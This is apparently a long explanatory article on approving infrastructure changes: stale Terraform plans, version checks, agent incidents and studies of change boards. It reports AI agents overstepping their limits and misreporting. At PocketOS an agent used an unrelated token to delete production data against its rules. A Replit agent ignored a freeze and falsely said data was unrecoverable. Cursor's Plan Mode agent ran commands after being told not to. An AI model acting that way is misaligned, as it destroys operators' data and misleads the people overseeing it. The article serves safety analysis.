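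Human approval can also go out of date before the plan is applied. The delayed Enactor was like a pipeline that gets approval at 10:00 and applies the plan at 14:00. Its check was correct when it ran, but the Enactor never repeated it. The locks did not help, because they made the Enactors run one at a time without ensuring that the one holding the lock had the newer plan. Human approval usually adds a longer delay than a few failed attempts to get a lock.

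The same sequence could not happen between two ordinary Terraform runs that share a state file. The lock would stop them from running at the same time, and the serial check would reject the older plan. The outage is also not evidence of how well people review plans. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the old plan was wrong when the Planner made it, so a reviewer would have had no reason to reject it then.

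Howard also said that most new plans handled non-urgent capacity additions or traffic shifts, and that the fault would never have been exposed if AWS had made fewer plans. In terms of the model, AWS could have lowered r. An early design review would not have helped, because the fault came later. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) recounts that AWS built a mathematical model of the system after the outage and found that the original design was sound but that incremental changes had since introduced the fault.

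### Rechecking, expiry and the cost of approving again

The obvious remedy is to check again at the moment of each write. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this on a database that simulated sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. In many trials, a second program changed the data just before the agent's write, but only some of these changes made the write unsafe.

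Writing without a check was unsafe in 45.5% of the trials. Checking first and writing in a separate step was unsafe just as often, because the researchers timed the change to fall between the two steps. In a more realistic test with random timing, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with the separate check. Even an imperfect recheck therefore removes most of the risk if it runs milliseconds rather than hours before the write.

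A version condition closes the remaining gap by making the check part of the write. The database accepts the write only if the resource still has the version number it had when the agent read it. Kubernetes supports this through its `resourceVersion` field. In the tests, a version condition on each resource let through no unsafe writes of the kinds the operations' rules covered, but it also blocked 80% of the writes where the change had been harmless. A single version number for the whole system blocked all of those harmless cases. Terraform's serial is closer to the system-wide number, because it rises when any resource in the state file changes. It is also weaker, because it doesn't rise when someone changes a server by hand.

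Zheng and colleagues got the best results with explicit conditions, such as "promote this snapshot only if it still passes validation". These blocked every unsafe write they covered and no harmless cases. But they missed all five hazards that nobody had written into them, including the deletion of a file that another job had just started to use. The version condition caught three of those five, so it is worth having both kinds of condition.

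The software around the agent, rather than the model, should record the version number. In tests that relied on the number the model wrote into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models often wrote the wrong one. The explanation for a refusal also affects how often agents retry. When agents learned only that the version had changed and got an outdated copy of the data, they tried the unsafe write again in 48.2% of cases. This fell to 1.6% when they learned which condition had failed and what the current value was. These tests used small open models. Stronger ones may retry less often, but the system must still block the unsafe write when they do.

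Approvals can also expire. HashiCorp's hosted service may discard a saved plan that nobody confirms within a few weeks, which is far too long to prevent staleness. To keep the chance of a relevant change below 10% at r = 0.5, an approval would have to expire about 12 minutes after Terraform computed the plan. At r = 2 the limit is about three minutes, which leaves little time to review the plan.

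Every check that rejects stale plans sends some of them back to the reviewer. If relevant changes occur at random, r times per hour on average, and each one restarts a review that takes t hours, a plan needs e^(rt) reviews on average. At one relevant change every two hours, that is more than seven reviews if each takes four hours, but only 1.13 if each takes 15 minutes. Repeated reviews add to a workload that may already be too large, and someone who sees nearly the same plan for the seventh time is unlikely to read it closely.

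HashiCorp recommends allowing only one outstanding plan at a time, so that plans don't invalidate one another. But ten plans that each take four hours to approve would then take 40 hours. Locking slows agents in a similar way. In tasks that Lyu and colleagues chose because the agents' work overlapped, agents using conventional locking were only 1.04 times as fast as they were working one after another. Lyu and colleagues instead notify an agent of a conflicting change and let it decide whether its work needs repair, which made the agents 1.4 times as fast. In 5% of trials with an inexpensive model, the agent misjudged whether a notification was relevant. This method would also be a problem for oversight, because the agent would be deciding whether its own approval was still valid.

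A pipeline can save reviewers some work by computing a new plan just before the apply and asking for approval again only if it differs from the approved one. Terraform has no command for comparing two plans, but a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another thread on HashiCorp's forum, suggests printing both as text and comparing the output. This would reveal the open port 22, but it probably wouldn't stop the pipeline from deleting the shop's first web server, because the new plan would still list the same single deletion. To prevent that, the reviewer would have to approve the deletion on the condition that the second server is healthy, and the pipeline would have to check this immediately before deleting anything.

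## What happened when AI agents changed live infrastructure?

Most published accounts of agents damaging live systems come from the people who ran those systems, and a few come from leaked documents. Not many give enough detail to show whether a plan existed, who read it and whether an approval gate would have stopped the change. The fullest account is from DataTalks.Club, where the agent used Terraform and the engineer watching it later explained what he had and hadn't noticed.

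### DataTalks.Club: a hundred resources instead of six

On the night of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the whole platform where DataTalks.Club students submit their homework. DataTalks.Club's free courses in data engineering and machine learning have drawn more than 100,000 sign-ups. Alexey Grigorev, who runs it, hosts the platform on AWS and manages it with Terraform, which he also teaches. He was trying to move a different website to AWS when the agent deleted the platform. He described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), on his newsletter alexeyondata.

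The agent had advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate. He instead put it in the same Terraform configuration as the course platform, because sharing the existing private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said the platform's test and production versions also shared one state file. He worked alone and had seen no reason to separate them.

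Around 10 p.m. the agent ran a Terraform plan. Grigorev expected five or six new resources, but the plan listed about a hundred. While he was still taking this in, the agent began applying the plan, because he had turned off the prompts that make Claude Code ask before it runs a command. He stopped it and asked why there were so many resources. The state file was on his old laptop, although he had assumed it was in AWS's online storage. Without the file, Terraform had begun to create everything again, as in the example of the online shop, and had already created some duplicates.

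An approval gate would very likely have prevented this apply by making it wait until Grigorev had read the plan. The plan was accurate, he knew the platform well, and he could tell from the number alone that something was wrong. Without the duplicates he would have had nothing to clean up, and the agent deleted the platform during the clean-up.

### The destroy command that he accepted

Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. According to Rootly's interview, he told it that this was production and that he wanted to see the list first. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them, which sounded right to him. He does not say in either of his accounts that he checked a list before the deletions began.

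Meanwhile Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old laptop, including the state file, and copied the archive to his new laptop. He thought the clean-up had finished, and he pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the old resources with the new ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder and replaced the current state file with the production one, which Grigorev didn't notice.

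Some of the duplicates were hard to delete one at a time, so the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource in the state file. It said that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. This would have been true an hour earlier, but the state file now listed the course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, private network, application servers and load balancers. Grigorev found out when the website stopped loading.

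Retellings can give the impression that nobody consulted Grigorev. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop that confused the automation, and doesn't mention that Grigorev had accepted the command. His accounts differ slightly on how he accepted it. In his post, the agent announces what it will do and he doesn't stop it, while in the interview it asks and he thinks "makes sense". When a reader of alexeyondata asked whether a check before sensitive operations would have helped, Grigorev replied that the same thing would most likely have happened, because he saw the agent running `terraform destroy` and "was fine with it", unaware that the state file had changed.

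His answer exposes a weakness in a common kind of approval gate, where the agent asks permission by showing the command it wants to run. The command `terraform destroy` looks the same whether the state file lists a few leftover duplicates or an entire business's infrastructure. Grigorev would have approved it thinking it applied to a different set of resources from the one Terraform acted on.

Terraform does compute a plan for a destroy, but Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve command", so it didn't wait for his approval. If Terraform had waited, he could have read the list of deletions, though he might still have missed the problem. The duplicates came from the same configuration files as the production resources, so they had the same addresses. If the online shop made this mistake with its first web server, the plan to delete the duplicate would begin like this:

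```
  # aws_instance.web_1 will be destroyed
  - resource "aws_instance" "web_1" {
      - id = "i-0f93" -> null
```

The plan to delete the real server would have looked much the same, except for `i-0a41` in the third line, and few people know these IDs by heart. The length of the list would have been a better clue. Grigorev had interrupted the first apply, and the agent had already deleted some of what it created, so the correct list would have been short. He had noticed the hundred resources an hour earlier, so he would probably have noticed a long list of deletions too, but by then he was tired of the clean-up and expected to see deletions.

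A saved plan would have been safer. If the agent had saved a destroy plan before it unpacked the archive, Terraform would have rejected that plan afterwards, because the two state files had different lineage IDs. Instead, the agent ran a new destroy, which computed its plan from whatever state file was in the folder, so the check on saved plans never ran.

### The missing backups and the recovery

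At first Grigorev wasn't worried, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 a.m. In the AWS console he could see a record of the latest backup, but the backup itself was gone. AWS had deleted the automatic backups along with the database. He hadn't known it would do that, and a destroy plan doesn't list such backups. A reader of his newsletter pointed out that he could have changed the settings to keep the backups and take a final snapshot.

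Grigorev's support contract didn't let him open a technical ticket, so around midnight he upgraded it, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support staff answered within 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account, but they needed an internal team to restore it. While he waited, he was working out how to rescue the course in progress, and he expected the older courses' data to be lost permanently. The snapshot became available 24 hours after the deletion, and the recovered table of course answers had 1,943,200 rows.

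He noticed the deletion quickly and could rebuild the network and servers fairly quickly from the configuration files, but he could not restore the homework submissions that way. AWS happened to have kept a copy of the submissions, which he could not have known when he accepted the command.

Grigorev calls the incident his own fault. He now reads each plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform, tests nightly that one can be restored, and has turned on deletion protection. For the new site he set up a separate Terraform project but kept the same AWS account. He considers separate accounts and a formal approval pipeline excessive for one person. This is reasonable for a small platform, though it leaves the person who made the original mistake as the only reviewer.

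### PocketOS: a deletion with no plan

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database with a single request to its hosting provider, Railway. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) that the deletion took nine seconds.

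According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It needed an access token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed the agent to delete volumes anywhere in the account. The volume the agent deleted held production data.

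There was no plan to review. The agent sent Railway's API a deletion command with the volume's ID, and Railway carried it out. Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms this in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026). People using Railway's web dashboard could already review pending changes before deploying them and had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion. The agent's API request offered neither protection, so PocketOS could not have prevented that Friday's deletion by reviewing every change made through the dashboard.

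A permission prompt in Cursor might have stopped the request, but it would have given the reviewer little information. The command identified the volume only by a string beginning `3d2c42fb` and didn't mention production or the company's data. Someone who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it, though the word "delete" might have made them suspicious, since the task didn't call for deleting anything.

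PocketOS had written rules for the agent, and Crane reports that they forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. After the deletion, the agent wrote a message listing the rules it had broken and saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this message a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The message does show that the model had access to the rules when it wrote the message, but the rules didn't prevent the deletion.

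Cursor also has a "Plan Mode", unrelated to Terraform's plans, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. A restriction inside the agent's own software depends on that software working, but a token that can't delete volumes would have protected PocketOS even if Cursor failed.

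Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered a way to limit what a token could do. Crane writes that it didn't. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds of token, including one restricted to a single project, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make clear which to choose. Either way, the agent could use a token with access to the whole account.

The backups disappeared along with the volume. Crane first restored a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes him as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive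 stepped in. Railway keeps separate disaster backups that customers can't see. As with DataTalks.Club, the customer didn't know the provider held a copy and couldn't have relied on it in advance.

Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours as well. This would have worked better for PocketOS than most approval gates. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the loss, so he would have had almost two days left to undo it. He asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving by text message. An agent can type a name, so only approval by text message would reliably involve a person.

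Some later retellings get basic facts wrong. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, which only supplied the model. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says the agent found an AWS key. It found a Railway token, which restricting AWS keys would not have limited.

### Amazon's Kiro: was the cause AI or access rights?

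In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* (2026) summarises the report, and a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives the same account.

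Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same result. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their AWS spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption, which it calls brief without giving a duration.

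The two accounts are mostly compatible. According to the Financial Times, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon says that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In both accounts, the agent could delete something it should not have been able to delete. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same, but a person might not have chosen to, because deleting a whole environment is an unusual way for an engineer to fix a live system.

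It is unclear what the engineer saw. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, so someone had either changed this setting or approved the action. Amazon hasn't said which, and no one has published a plan. If Kiro worked through a tool such as CloudFormation or Terraform, a preview would have shown the deletion. If it sent commands directly to AWS, the commands may have been all there was to review.

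Afterwards AWS introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. This supports the report that there had been no second approver. It is also a sensible response if the cause was purely permissions, as Amazon maintains. However, Amazon's statement mentions peer review only for access, not for each change.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder cites a narrower denial, that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". A smaller internal failure may have occurred, but too little is known about it to draw any lesson.

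### Amazon's retail outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. In one of them, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop.

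Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon would start requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get permission from senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes. People often cite this rule as evidence that Amazon had returned to human approval. But Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers do not need senior sign-off, and its public statement calls reports of new approval requirements false. The peer review at AWS is better supported, since Amazon announced it itself.

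Amazon says that only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon's account is right, the agent changed nothing, and the engineer would have complied with a rule that a person must carry out every production change. A second reviewer who consulted the same wiki might have made the same mistake. Amazon adds that its systems let the error spread further than it should have, and an approval gate would not have fixed that either.

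### Replit and later cases

An earlier case made many of these problems widely known. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications from written requests. He reported on X that the agent had deleted a production database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored. As at PocketOS, the only safeguard was an instruction to the model. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate test databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without making changes.

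Such reports have continued with more capable models. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how an AI reported its mistake"; Antipov, 2026) described a case in which Claude Opus 5 confused a production database with a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. The mistake resembles the one at PocketOS, and reading the command more carefully wouldn't necessarily reveal it, because a command that is harmless in a test environment can look the same as one that destroys production data.

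In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish reality competition show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributes the loss of months of work to an agent with access to the production server. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, also treats the story as a report rather than an established fact. If it is accurate, neither a Terraform plan nor a drift report would have helped much, since they don't normally cover the files people store on a server.

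### What the cases have in common

| Incident | Was there a plan? | What did a person see beforehand? | What might have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club, first apply | Yes, about 100 creations | Grigorev saw it as the apply began | A pause for approval |
| DataTalks.Club, destroy | Yes, Terraform computes one for a destroy | The command, which he accepted | Approval of the list of deletions, or a saved plan |
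| PocketOS | No | Nothing | A limited token, or time to undo the deletion |
| AWS and Kiro | Unknown | Unknown | A second approver, if shown the deletion |
| Amazon's retail site | Unknown | The agent's advice, which an engineer followed | Correct documentation and limits on how far an error spreads |
| Replit | None reported | Nothing reported | A separate test database |
| Swedish television show | None reported | Unknown | No access to the finished edit, or an independent backup |

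DataTalks.Club is the only incident in which a plan clearly existed. Waiting for approval would almost certainly have stopped the first apply. Whether it would have stopped the destroy depends on what Grigorev was asked to approve, since he was willing to accept the command. At PocketOS, the agent used a route that had no plan, so better plan review would have changed nothing.

We can't tell from these cases how often agents damage live infrastructure. They became public because someone chose to write about them or leaked them to a newspaper. Grigorev, Crane and Lemkin all had an audience, and many companies would rather keep such a failure private. People rarely write about an agent that added a server without trouble. Sudden, complete deletions also make better stories than a firewall rule left open for months, so the sample probably overstates the share of failures that people notice at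 once.

A larger collection has the same problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, including one for agents, so it has an interest in the subject. More importantly, the number of changes that agents made successfully over the same period is unknown. The rate would be about 1.9% if the 188 cases came from 10,000 changes, but about 0.002% if they came from ten million. A fair comparison would also need the rate at which people with the same permissions cause similar damage. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

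## Do approval boards and peer review reduce failed changes?

Large organisations required engineers to get approval for production changes long before AI agents could make any. Their experience is the best available evidence on whether approval prevents failures. This evidence comes mostly from banks and software companies, and many of the changes had no Terraform plan. But the reviewers' job was much like approving a plan, because they had to decide from a description whether a change should go ahead.

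### What a change advisory board does

Many approval processes follow ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services. ISACA's *Speeding Up Software Delivery With Effective Change Management* quotes ITIL's definition of a change, which covers adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect an IT service. Opening a port and replacing a database both count as changes.

ITIL distinguishes standard, normal and emergency changes. A standard change is routine and low-risk, such as adding another web server of a size the online shop already uses. The organisation approves the procedure once, and engineers can then repeat it without asking again. A normal change needs its own assessment. An emergency change, such as a repair during an outage, goes through a shorter process because waiting would do more harm.

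A change advisory board (CAB) is a committee that reviews and authorises production changes, mainly normal ones. Its members usually come from several departments, and most had no part in writing the change. According to the Government of British Columbia's *Change Management*, a board should also approve standard changes, and a smaller board, usually with some of the same members, should handle emergencies. The software consultant Jez Humble points out on the blog Continuous Delivery (2010) that ITIL lets a board approve changes electronically and doesn't require every member to approve every change.

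The rules at Swedbank, Sweden's largest banking group by number of customers, show that an approval board is supposed to consider information that a Terraform plan doesn't contain. *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), by the Swedish financial regulator Finansinspektionen, describes these rules. The board had to weigh the bank's need for a change against its risks and consider how a failure would affect online and mobile banking. It also had to check the timing, for example against paydays, and ask what the bank had done to reduce the risk.

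Auditors also want evidence that the author of a change didn't approve it. This rule, known as separation or segregation of duties, is meant to keep any one person from controlling a change from start to finish. Someone who could both write and approve changes to a payroll system could divert money without anyone noticing. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google Cloud, studies how organisations deliver software. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) gives two examples of frameworks that require separation: the security standard for card payments and the risk framework that US federal agencies use.

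In *Accelerate* (2018), their book on DORA's research, Forsgren, Humble and Kim argue that separation of duties doesn't require an approval board, because a colleague on the same team can review the change if they had no part in writing it. Most software teams already do this kind of peer review when they merge code.

### The FCA's records of 2019

In February 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, published a review of more than a million production changes that a sample of firms had made in 2019. The review also drew on questionnaires and workshops. The firms averaged about 35,000 changes each, or 95 a day, according to FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK’s financial firms still rely on legacy tech*.

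The FCA writes in its summary that failed changes cause a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harm consumers and markets. More exactly, Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that change was the root cause of 24% of high-severity incidents but only 7.4% of all customer-facing ones. Incidents caused by a change therefore tend to be unusually serious.

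Few individual changes fail. Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives these rates:

| Type of change | Share that caused an incident | Incidents in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1.6% | 13,767 |
| Major changes | 3.8% | about 2,600 |
| Emergency changes | 1.5% | not given |

Judging by these numbers, the data set is somewhat smaller than the headline suggests. If 13,767 incidents are 1.6% of the total, there were about 860,000 changes, or roughly 25 firms at 35,000 changes each. The same arithmetic gives about 68,000 major changes, or 8% of the total. Major changes were more than twice as likely as the average change to cause an incident, but they accounted for less than a fifth of the incidents. Most failures would therefore still happen even if a board caught every bad major change.

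The boards approved 93% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms they rejected no changes all year. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". It suggested that boards may work more like flight control, coordinating when changes happen instead of judging whether they are safe. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) describes a tendency towards "rubber-stamping". The law firm also notes that most firms told the FCA they were confident in their ability to assess major changes, and suspects that they overestimated it.

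Workload may be part of the explanation. The average firm in the sample made about 2,800 major changes a year. If all of them went to a board that met for two hours every fortnight, the board would have just over a minute to review each one.

The review also found that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones, although some firms may have introduced new arrangements because they were already having incidents. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases also had higher success rates, but participants in the FCA's workshops said that some major changes can't be split up, particularly those that regulation requires. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), firms agreed that the main risk factor in high-risk projects was dependence on other projects. A board with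 members from several departments is better placed to notice such a dependence than a colleague who reads one team's code.

### What DORA's surveys found

DORA's evidence comes from surveys. Its first finding about approval appeared in Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, which analysed more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries. Teams that needed approval from outside the team, such as a board's, had lower "IT performance", while teams that relied on peer review had higher performance. External approval had a "negligible effect" on failed changes.

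IT performance in that report combined how often a team deployed, how long a change took to reach production, and how quickly the team recovered from a failure. The first two measure speed, which waiting for a board would naturally reduce. Slower delivery alone doesn't show that the wait is a waste of time.

The 2014 survey data were weak evidence on whether boards reduce failures. Puppet Labs dropped the change failure rate from its measure of performance because the rate didn't correlate significantly with the other components. The rate also didn't correlate strongly with any specific practice, including automated testing, which is meant to catch faulty changes. Since the survey couldn't detect a benefit from testing, its failure to detect one from boards is little evidence that boards don't help.

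*Accelerate* draws a stronger conclusion from the surveys up to 2017. Johnston (2021) quotes the passage in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*. External approval was associated with longer lead times, fewer deployments and slower recovery, and had no correlation with the change failure rate. The book calls it "worse than having no change approval process at all". According to Study Notes' *Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on the book, this applies to teams that needed external approval for every production change. When only high-risk changes needed approval, there was no significant correlation with performance. This second result gets much less attention, but is the relevant one for an organisation that wants a board only for its most dangerous changes.

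In 2019 DORA tested approval again with almost 1,000 respondents. Those whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failures. The data supported a possible mechanism for harm, in which more approvals slow delivery, so teams release larger batches less often, and larger batches are riskier. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be among the best performers, whatever the process was.

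Some details weaken the 2019 result. Low performers made up 12% of the sample, or roughly 120 people. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and acknowledges that they probably came from organisations already familiar with its ideas. The data come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether boards made teams worse or whether organisations with many failures set up boards. DORA checked for the effects of industry, company size and experience, but doesn't mention checking for the age of the systems. A bank with forty-year-old software may have a board because of that software, and the software may also be why it is slow.

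The surveys also measured failure coarsely. Respondents estimated their own change failure rate and chose one of six bands, the lowest being 0% to 15%. The FCA's figures of 1.6% for all changes and 3.8% for major changes both fall in that band. If a board cut a bank's failure rate from 3.8% to 1.9%, the bank's answer to DORA would stay the same. The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that boards don't fix very high failure rates, but almost no evidence about whether they help organisations whose changes rarely fail.

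### Forrester and the later updates

*The New Change Management*, by the market research company Forrester, reports a more favourable result for change management in general. Effective change management had one of the strongest correlations with availability, the share of time that a system is working. However, sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability, business results or failure rates. The correlation between effective change management and availability may also be partly circular, since people whose systems rarely fail are more likely to describe their change management as effective.

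Forrester also warns against reading DORA's research as a case for having no process, because in its view the research only compares centralised with decentralised approval. This is a sensible reading of DORA's recommendations, which favour peer review. But *Accelerate* does compare external approval with having no process, and its evidence can't really support the claim that external approval is worse.

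Later work hasn't settled the matter. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020), which draws on a separate survey, agrees with DORA in associating effective change management with automated testing and less manual approval. DORA's guidance still rests on the 2019 results, and its newer research concerns AI. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI increases the amount of software that teams deliver but often reduces stability. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) tracks work from the first request to production and finds that volume has risen and quality has fallen. Faros, which sells engineering analytics, disputes DORA's view that good engineering foundations protect a team from this decline. Both findings suggest that approval now has more bad changes to catch, but they don't show which form of approval catches them.

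### Why a high approval rate proves little

An excellent board and a useless one could both produce the FCA's 93% approval rate. Suppose teams propose 1,000 major changes, the board rejects 70, and 3.8% of the other 930 cause an incident. The board helped a lot if most of the 70 would have caused incidents, but very little if only about 3.8% of them would have.

| | Board rejects at random | Board rejects only bad changes |
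|---|---|---|
| Approved changes that fail | 35 | 35 |
| Rejected changes that would have failed | about 3 | 70 |
| Failures without the board | about 38 | 105 |

The first board prevents 7% of failures and the second prevents two-thirds, but their published figures are the same because nobody finds out whether the rejected changes would have failed.

Even a board that rejects nothing may reduce failed changes. An engineer who expects difficult questions may test more carefully, write a recovery plan or drop a bad idea before the meeting. A board may also approve a change on condition that the team moves it to a quieter night, which would still count as an approval. These effects are plausible, but the FCA's figures contain no direct evidence of them.

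The high failure rate of major changes doesn't show that boards are ineffective either, because major changes are more complex and would probably fail more often under any process. Emergency changes get less scrutiny, yet they fail slightly less often than average. The FCA suggested that people are more alert to risk in an emergency, or that an incident is often already open when the change is made. A failed repair may then be recorded as part of the existing incident rather than as a new one.

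A burdensome process can also distort these categories. *Is it time to change change management*, from AXELOS, which then owned ITIL, warns that people get around slow approvals by declaring emergencies and asking for forgiveness afterwards. If enough harmless changes go through as emergencies, the failure rate will fall for emergency changes and rise for those left to the board.

The FCA's review has an important advantage over the surveys because it uses records of changes and incidents instead of respondents' estimates. But none of its reported findings compares similar changes with and without a board. A good test would randomly assign comparable changes to a board or a colleague, count the failures, and record every change the reviewers rejected or altered. Neither the FCA nor DORA did this. The evidence suggests that sending every change to a board is slow and has no demonstrated benefit,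 while the value of a board for a few high-risk changes is unknown. Peer review's effect on failures is almost as uncertain, and the main argument for it is that it satisfies separation of duties with less delay.

### Swedbank: a change the board never saw

On 28 April 2022, Swedbank changed one of its most critical IT systems so that the bank could report information under new EU sanctions against Russia. Forty-nine services depended on the system, including online and mobile banking. Someone set its parameters incorrectly by hand. That evening the system stopped about 1.7 million deposits, and almost 960,000 customers saw the wrong balance. About 160,000 of them couldn't make payments.

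The repair also delayed 2.1 million payments through Bankgiro, a Swedish payment system, and doubled some customers' cash deposits, which led some of them to spend money they didn't have. Swedbank considered the technical errors fixed on 4 May.

The bank's rules required the board to assess the change because it took place outside maintenance hours, but the board never received it. According to Finansinspektionen, there was also no formal change request, risk assessment, recovery plan or formal approval. The company that developed the system had earlier expressed at least some uncertainty about the idea, and Swedbank didn't tell it that the change was going ahead.

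Finansinspektionen fined Swedbank 850 million Swedish kronor, out of a possible 7.1 billion. Swedbank argued that its policies were adequate and that several layers of staff and external auditors checked compliance. The regulator replied that good procedures aren't enough if the bank can't make sure people follow them, and none of the bank's controls had caught the deviation. The regulator treated the case as a single event because it had found no evidence that Swedbank regularly broke its own rules.

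Swedbank's change board had no opportunity to approve or reject the change that caused the bank's outage. The outage therefore can't show that boards and manual approvals don't reduce risk, as an engineer at Kosli, a company that sells software for tracking changes, argues in an essay. sysdesign-wiki's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* summarises the essay. The board might have missed the wrong parameter, as a reviewer might miss one wrong value in a long plan. But its rules required it to ask about paydays, and the change went in when most people were receiving their salaries and paying bills. The board could also have insisted on a recovery plan. Swedbank thought that skipping the process had probably slowed the analysis and made the damage worse.

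Swedbank did not meet the third condition of meaningful review, that a refusal stops the change, because staff could change the system without the board's agreement. After the outage, the bank began building a function into the system to ensure that changes went through the process, and introduced more mandatory training.

### What carries over to changes written by agents

As at Swedbank, an approval rule restrains agents only if they follow it or the system blocks unapproved changes. At PocketOS, the agent had a token that allowed it to delete the volume, so no approval board could have stopped it. A bank can train its staff to use the process and discipline those who don't, but with an agent it has to rely on instructions, which failed at PocketOS and Replit, or on permissions.

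DORA's guidance warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and this is equally true when an agent wrote the change. The finding that large changes are riskier should also apply to agents, as far as it reflects the systems and not their authors, because a plan with a hundred actions has more ways to go wrong than a plan with two. But slow approval may not lead agents to submit larger batches. People save up changes because each request is tedious, whereas an agent can submit forty small requests as easily as one large one. The delay may then create a longer queue for reviewers instead of a bigger batch.

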